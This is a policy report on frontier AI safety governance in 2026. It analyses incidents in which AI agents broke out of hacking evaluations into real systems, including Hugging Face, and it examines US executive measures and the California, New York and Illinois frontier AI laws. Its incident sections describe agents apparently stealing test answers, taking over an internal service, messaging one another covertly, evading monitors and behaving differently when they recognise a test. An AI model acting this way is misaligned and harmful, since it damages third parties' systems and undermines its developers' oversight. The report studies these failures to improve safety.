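The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented failure of a frontier developer's protocol. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could really do. Agents running on both models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, apparently to steal the test's answers. OpenAI's staff or systems had noticed something wrong three times before that:

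| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
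| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and fixed it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff stopped the test and told Hugging Face the next day |

Monitoring worked better than the response to it. Each earlier warning reached somebody, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected them. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviors staff must escalate and who can order a pause. It also says that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. If so, the company had the right safeguard but had not applied it where its most capable model was running.

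Hugging Face's defenses detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

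The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The damage fell far short of the legal definitions of a catastrophe, but the incident involved loss of control, one of the dangers that frontier protocols are supposed to prevent.

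OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped its hacking tests the same day, notified the organizations on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Two of the organizations had not noticed the break-ins either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

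The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the environment had internet access. The most serious of the three incidents exposed several hundred rows of an organization's data. Neither company had properly checked the environment before the tests or watched the tests as they ran. Anthropic wrote in a follow-up a month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense". It had spent the spring strengthening its security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It has since added a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and it asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every test.

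On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents using OpenAI's models had also overstepped in British tests. OpenAI disclosed two further escapes on August 4, according to Constantin (2026) in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, and Meta disclosed a case of its own.

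In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, tests meant to reduce risk created it. When a model is tested with its safeguards off, the developer depends entirely on the test environment to contain it. The protocols covered the danger of releasing a capable model in far more detail than the danger of testing one. Disclosure did work as intended, though. One company's announcement led another to find break-ins that nobody had noticed.

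### Evidence that particular steps help

Anthropic has run one of the few experiments with a real comparison. In reinforcement learning, a badly built task lets a model earn its reward by cheating, so reviewing the tasks is a safety step. To test how much this review matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that its reviewers had flagged as open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and try to evade safety monitors. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the hacking simulations.

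This is fairly good evidence that filtering out bad training tasks makes a model safer. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself, another AI model simulated the computer systems, and real training would contain a smaller share of flawed tasks. Anthropic's own filter has also been imperfect. During a review that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for various problems, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings.

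In OpenAI's testing since the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never went beyond its authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases according to *GPT-6 Astra*, or 56% by another of the company's counts. Astra is a different model with different training, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change in the protocol. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also added a warning that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

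### Why test results can mislead

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers that it thought they were testing it (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in its November system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

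Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 41% of tests, the measured rate will be 5.9%. If it recognizes 95% of them, the measured rate will be 0.5%, one-twentieth of the rate in real tasks. These figures illustrate how large the error could be, but they do not estimate Astra's true rate, because a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily change its behavior.

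The Anthropic incidents show the opposite mistake, in which a model takes a real system for a test. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet and reasoned that, if so, its plan would be a real attack. It then concluded that everything was a simulation, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. A model that expects tests everywhere may treat other real systems the same way. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model what it must not do, such as use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.

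Tests can also underrate a model's ability because refusals count as wrong answers. If a model answers 120 of 200 biology questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 40, its raw score is 60%. But if it could have answered all the refused questions correctly, its real ability is 80%. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a passage from the Astra card saying that OpenAI reports the higher figure as a cautious upper limit. This is sensible for safety, but it makes trends harder to interpret. The post suggests that a few of Astra's large gains probably came from the adjustment for refusals.

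The strength of the evidence from a test also depends on how many times the developer runs it. If a system fails a test at rate p and the developer runs the test n times, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the rule of thumb that after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 such runs, for example, it could still be about 3%.

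Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs work out to about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have only a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, and would need about 70,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high with reasonable confidence. The average also understates the risk in some tests, because four of the six break-ins came from a single scenario. Customers may give a popular agent millions of tasks a day, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still happen often in use.

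### Missing comparisons and incomplete reports

To show that protocols prevent harm, researchers would need to compare similar developers with and without them, but no suitable comparison group exists. The companies without a published framework, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in their models, their customers and how much they disclose. The two companies with the best grades also disclosed the most serious incidents of 2026. This is more likely because they have the most capable models, run many hacking tests and look hard for failures than because their frameworks cause harm.

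Catastrophes are too rare for their frequency to show whether safety protocols work. Even three years of frontier safety policies without a catastrophe would be statistically compatible with an average of one a year. If protocols had cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, which would be a great success, nobody could detect the change in the record for many decades. Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller failures and near-misses, and assume that whatever reduces those also reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

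Most of what the public knows about the smaller failures comes from the companies responsible. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did examine the OpenAI agents' behavior. Three of their staff spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. According to Redwood Research, the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so it did not assess whether the repaired protocol would work.

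Self-reporting also rewards companies that don't look for incidents, because a company that never searched would have nothing to disclose. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched. It also published the number of runs it reviewed, which makes its count more informative than NHTSA's crash data. California now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the public can't obtain those reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will start publishing its own report on the incidents in 2027.

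Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but "is not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". It counts more safety benchmarks, company policies and government institutes. These counts measure effort, which does not guarantee safety. OpenAI had a framework, an internal safety panel and working monitors when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some individual steps, such as screening training tasks and disclosing incidents, have shown useful results, but no one has measured how a whole protocol affects the risk of catastrophe.

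## What has the executive branch done without a new statute?

In 2026 the Trump administration tested frontier models by agreement, set up a voluntary pre-release review, used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and signed a safety pledge with six companies. None of these actions required a vote in Congress. Only the export controls were compulsory, and Congress had not written the law behind them with AI models in mind.

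| Measure | What companies promised or had to do | Who can check | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Give the center access to models before release | The center's staff | No penalty |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Offer models with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days of review | The National Security Agency and other agencies, with classified tests | No penalty |
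| Export controls on Anthropic, June 12 to 30 | Get a license before any foreign national uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Joint Commitment, September 29 | Run four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | No penalty in the accord |
| Task force, announced October 4 | Meet the accord's deadlines, set in December | The task force, by asking the companies | No announced penalty |

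### Testing by agreement

CAISI's testing agreements, which began in 2024, are the oldest of these measures. The center's staff can tell a developer about a dangerous ability before release, but they can't delay the release. The public learns the results only if the center or the developer publishes them.

Testing a model before release also does not guarantee that it will avoid government restrictions. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK's institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the government restricted the model three days after the launch.

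### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computers. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role.

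The NSA's director uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

This definition depends on what a model can do, unlike the 10^26 threshold in state laws, which depends on how much computing went into the model. But the definition covers only hacking. If Tern 5 could help biology graduates make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, the review would not apply to it. If it was strong at hacking and Tern Labs planned to give it to partners on October 1, the government could have access from September 1.

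The order provides no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and no power to stop a release if the reviewers find something alarming. Section 3 also says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, the order did not change agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5

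On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

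The government did not publish the directive, and Anthropic wrote that it contained no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed only that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

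Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the government had forced a model offline for something competitors' models could still do. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government had not published any evidence that could be used to check the company's account.

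#### The legal authority

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the department's legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department does this in a private "is-informed" letter. It has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* in the online law journal Just Security.

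Applying these powers to Fable 5 stretched them in three ways:

- The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The department did not identify that item, and it had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- A person who sends a question to Anthropic's servers gets an answer but not the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let it regulate remote access, which suggests that it lacked the power.
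- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the directive applied to foreigners everywhere, including allies.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended 18 days after they began, so a court may find nothing left to decide. That would leave the legal questions open the next time the department sends such a letter.

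#### How the controls ended

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

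Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. In a letter reported by DW, the German broadcaster, Lutnick linked the end of the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The commitments were formally voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated them while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market.

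#### Arguments for and against the directive

Mayer Brown calls the worldwide license requirement unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The directive's speed was also an advantage, because even a few weeks of hearings could have given attackers time to exploit the jailbreak if it had unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities. No other federal power was clearly available, and the episode led to a stronger safeguard.

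But a nationality rule did not fit the danger well, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. Anthropic also had to comply before it had a written explanation or a published standard to meet. It argued that if the government recalled every developer's models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting it. Outsiders could not test that suspicion because the directive was secret.

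The lack of due process is a stronger objection than Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor, because it holds even if the government was right about the danger. The government could have acted immediately and still provided its reasons and a way to appeal within days. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish technical criteria that apply to all developers. Anthropic is drafting a proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could be a basis for such criteria. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

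Anthropic does not oppose government power over releases. It wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". (The emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act are one attempt to write such a process.)

### The voluntary review since June

Developers began to cooperate with the government before the review program existed. On June 26 another company, which had shown the government its next models, announced that it would release them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown. A voluntary arrangement can therefore change a release, though the company had good reason to think that refusing would be risky, since the government had issued its directive to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

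The White House completed the framework in August but still hadn't published it a month later, so outsiders couldn't tell which developers took part or what the reviewers did with their findings. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, so part of the program would stay secret even if the White House published the rest. Publishing a hacking test could help attackers, but the government could publish the procedure and say how many models it has reviewed without revealing the tests.

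### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which has four layers:

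1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

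The second layer addresses OpenAI's failure to act on its own warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. If companies carry it out, it would also be new for much of the industry, since most of the frameworks SaferAI graded got no credit for internal audit.

The external auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its classifier to stop half of all dangerous requests, and the classifier does so, the company passes. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show it to the government or the public.

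Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signers agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that lied about its compliance might still face a lawsuit for deceiving the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI, but a company that openly withdrew would be harder to sue.

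### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump planned for it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that he did not say what powers it would have.

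One official in the leadership has relevant enforcement powers. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. But in September, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and left out the FTC.

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on December 3. (The White House now lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent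 board committee review compliance by that date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can see on January 1 whether a company has announced a roadmap. The rest is harder to check. Stan notes that the auditors, once hired, have no deadline to finish their work. They could also start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit, and the company writes those standards itself.

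### The case for self-regulation, and the reply

When the administration presented the accord, Vance praised it for favoring cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, and that law enforcement would catch people who misuse them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had already made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

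Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies signed it 11 weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while legislation was stalled in Congress. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

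Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Companies can also withdraw from voluntary terms that become burdensome, as they did with pledges to pause, and a later president could abandon the accord as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. The administration has also tried to limit binding alternatives through a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

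When the administration was worried about a particular model, it used export law to force the whole product offline rather than rely on self-policing. It used export law because it had no power designed for the purpose, such as authority to require a specific fix by a set date. Anthropic then had good reason to resent federal intervention, but on the day the controls ended it called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

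## What have California, New York and Illinois put into law?

California, New York and Illinois have written penalties into law, while the White House accord has none for the six companies that signed it if they break their promises. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. By then, pressure from the technology industry had weakened the requirements that the legislature passed that summer, Andrews reported. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes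 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. California's act is therefore the only one whose results can be judged so far.

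Lawmakers in New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53 word for word. The table compares the text of SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds |
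| Safety framework | Must describe the developer's approach to ten topics | Must describe the same topics "in detail" | Same as California |
| Transparency report | Due by release, with intended uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments and outsiders' role in them | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Reportable incident | Four kinds, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | Same | Same |
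| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Audit | None | None | Every year, by an independent third party |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents; large developers need an anonymous channel | No section on them | Similar to California |
| Rulemaking power | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incidents | Broad, including extra reporting duties | None stated |
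| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the last row, and only against large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But none of the acts sets a fine for a smaller company that fails to do so.

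Nine of the framework's ten topics cover most of the steps Tern Labs followed: capability thresholds, safeguards, the release decision, outside assessment, security of the weights, incident response, internal governance, updates and risks from internal use. The tenth is the use of outside standards. Monitoring customers' use after release is not a separate topic, though a developer could include it under incident response.

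### How a company's own protocol becomes binding

Each act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. The developer, rather than legislators, can therefore decide how to test a model for dangerous biology skills and how many failures are too many, and it is then legally required to follow those decisions.

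Suppose Tern Labs has more than $500 million in revenue and its framework allows no more than 0.5% of dangerous requests through its safeguards, but 3.2% get through in the first full test. If Tern released the model anyway, the release itself would violate SB 53, and the attorney general would not have to prove that it harmed anyone. Without SB 53, California would have to prove that the company had deceived the public or broken some other general law.

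This technique applies to companies that would otherwise have published nothing, and it lets outsiders compare companies' protocols. A company can also replace an outdated test without waiting for a new statute. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Outsiders previously had no regular source of that information.

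But the company can change its promises. It must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days, though no official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. If Tern raised its limit from 0.5% to 4% the day before launch, it could release the model that had failed its test. The acts do not make clear whether the old text would bind Tern until it published the new one.

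The technique also gives companies a reason to promise less. A rival that promises only to "sufficiently minimize" risk, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, could release a model with the same 3.2% failure rate, and the state would struggle to prove a violation. No good evidence yet shows whether companies are responding this way. Anthropic dropped its firmer commitments to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the law played a part.

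Some companies also keep their legal commitments separate from their other policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company complies with state law, while its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework. No court has ruled on whether both documents count as the company's "frontier AI framework". If only the governance document does, California might be unable to enforce the promise to halt.

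### No minimum quality

A framework has to address all ten topics, but the acts don't say how well. Bullock doesn't think California can realistically use SB 53 to make xAI replace its cursory framework with one as detailed as those its competitors typically publish.

A company that writes a detailed framework therefore takes on more legal risk. An attorney general could check whether OpenAI applied the safeguards it had specified for a particular level, but would find few specific promises to check in a document like xAI's. Because the penalties cover failure to publish a "compliant document", the state might argue that a very vague framework doesn't "describe" an approach, though that argument is also untested.

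Bullock nevertheless approves of California's light touch. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which the government trusts companies to design their own practices but checks their claims. One of the report's writers now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic.

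So far, California has done more to trust than to verify. Under SB 53, a framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the act does not require the company to hire any. Illinois does require a yearly audit, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules, and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This would expose a company that ignored its own framework, but one that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. (The company also chooses and pays its auditor.)

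New York has the best chance of raising the quality of frameworks because its new office could make rules specifying what it means to describe a practice "in detail." Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as a federal department could. A bill by Senator Gounardes, published by the New York State Senate, would go further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028.

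### Where NIST guidance enters

All three acts list first how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards", and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. NIST's guidance is the obvious national source, though none of the acts names NIST in that clause. A company has to describe how it approaches such standards, but it doesn't have to follow the AI RMF or the draft on misuse risk. It could say that it has considered them and prefers its own methods.

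A specific answer has much stronger legal effects. If Tern Labs writes that it will run every benchmark according to AI 800-2, NIST's draft on automated testing, it makes that guidance part of its framework. Skipping a step could then violate state law, even though NIST calls the guidance voluntary. Tern would also need to say which version it means, because NIST can revise the draft.

Federal guidance can also become part of state law through the rules on reporting incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then follow the federal document instead, but breaking the federal standard would also violate SB 53. New York has a similar option. Illinois must designate any federal rules that qualify, but only if they also require independent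 audits, which no federal law yet requires of frontier developers.

### The first year of SB 53

Developers have published frameworks, and California has opened a confidential portal where companies and members of the public can report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because the reports are confidential, nobody outside the government can tell how many have arrived. The state's first summary of them is due from January 1, 2027, along with a separate summary of whistleblowers' reports and recommendations on whether to update the act's definitions.

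The first public complaint came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. The Midas Project is the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI over Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that SB 53 requires little of companies, which must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

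Any penalty under SB 53 would require a lawsuit by Attorney General Rob Bonta, who appears not to have sought any penalties under the law by early December 2026. His November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws. He has also been building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation concerns sexualized images made without people's consent, not catastrophic risk.

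#### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

The Hugging Face break-in seems like just the kind of event a frontier law should cover. But the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
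- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it did not fit the first three descriptions. Only the fourth requires no actual harm. To apply it to agents that escaped from a test, the state would have needed to find both that they had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe was materially higher.

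Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a weights incident until somebody died or was hurt. By then, the best chance to limit the damage might have passed. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not help. The draft of the federal Great American AI Act drops the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

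If the Hugging Face break-in had counted as a reportable incident, and OpenAI had discovered it on July 20, the day it told Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it to California. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before either deadline. The law would be more useful against a company that wanted to keep such an event secret.

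State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had sponsored a broader bill, SB 1047, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. The *Trust but Verify* report concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

#### Which employees can speak up

Staff might report dangers that fall outside these definitions, but SB 53's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who maintains Tern's servers might notice that agents have taken over an internal service, but the special protection may not apply if the engineer isn't responsible for managing such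 risks.

Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53. The gap is therefore narrower than "illusion" suggests, but it matters most when a company is doing something dangerous that breaks no law. Such cases are easy to imagine because there are so few legal requirements for frontier models. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of its AI act in good faith.

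### Burden and cost

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law. After the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) by amending it "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request suggests that OpenAI did not find the existing duties very costly, though it also had a reputation to repair.

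Audits have met more resistance. Some industry groups objected to Illinois's audit requirement, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Audits add a new yearly expense, whereas the leading developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards before the states required them.

There appears to be no reliable public estimate of developers' compliance costs. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the states' programs, but neither act sets an amount. New York's office will divide its operating expenses proportionally among the companies, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill text has a similar rule. Developers must also file statements about their ownership and contacts, and can owe $1,000 for each day a filing is missing.

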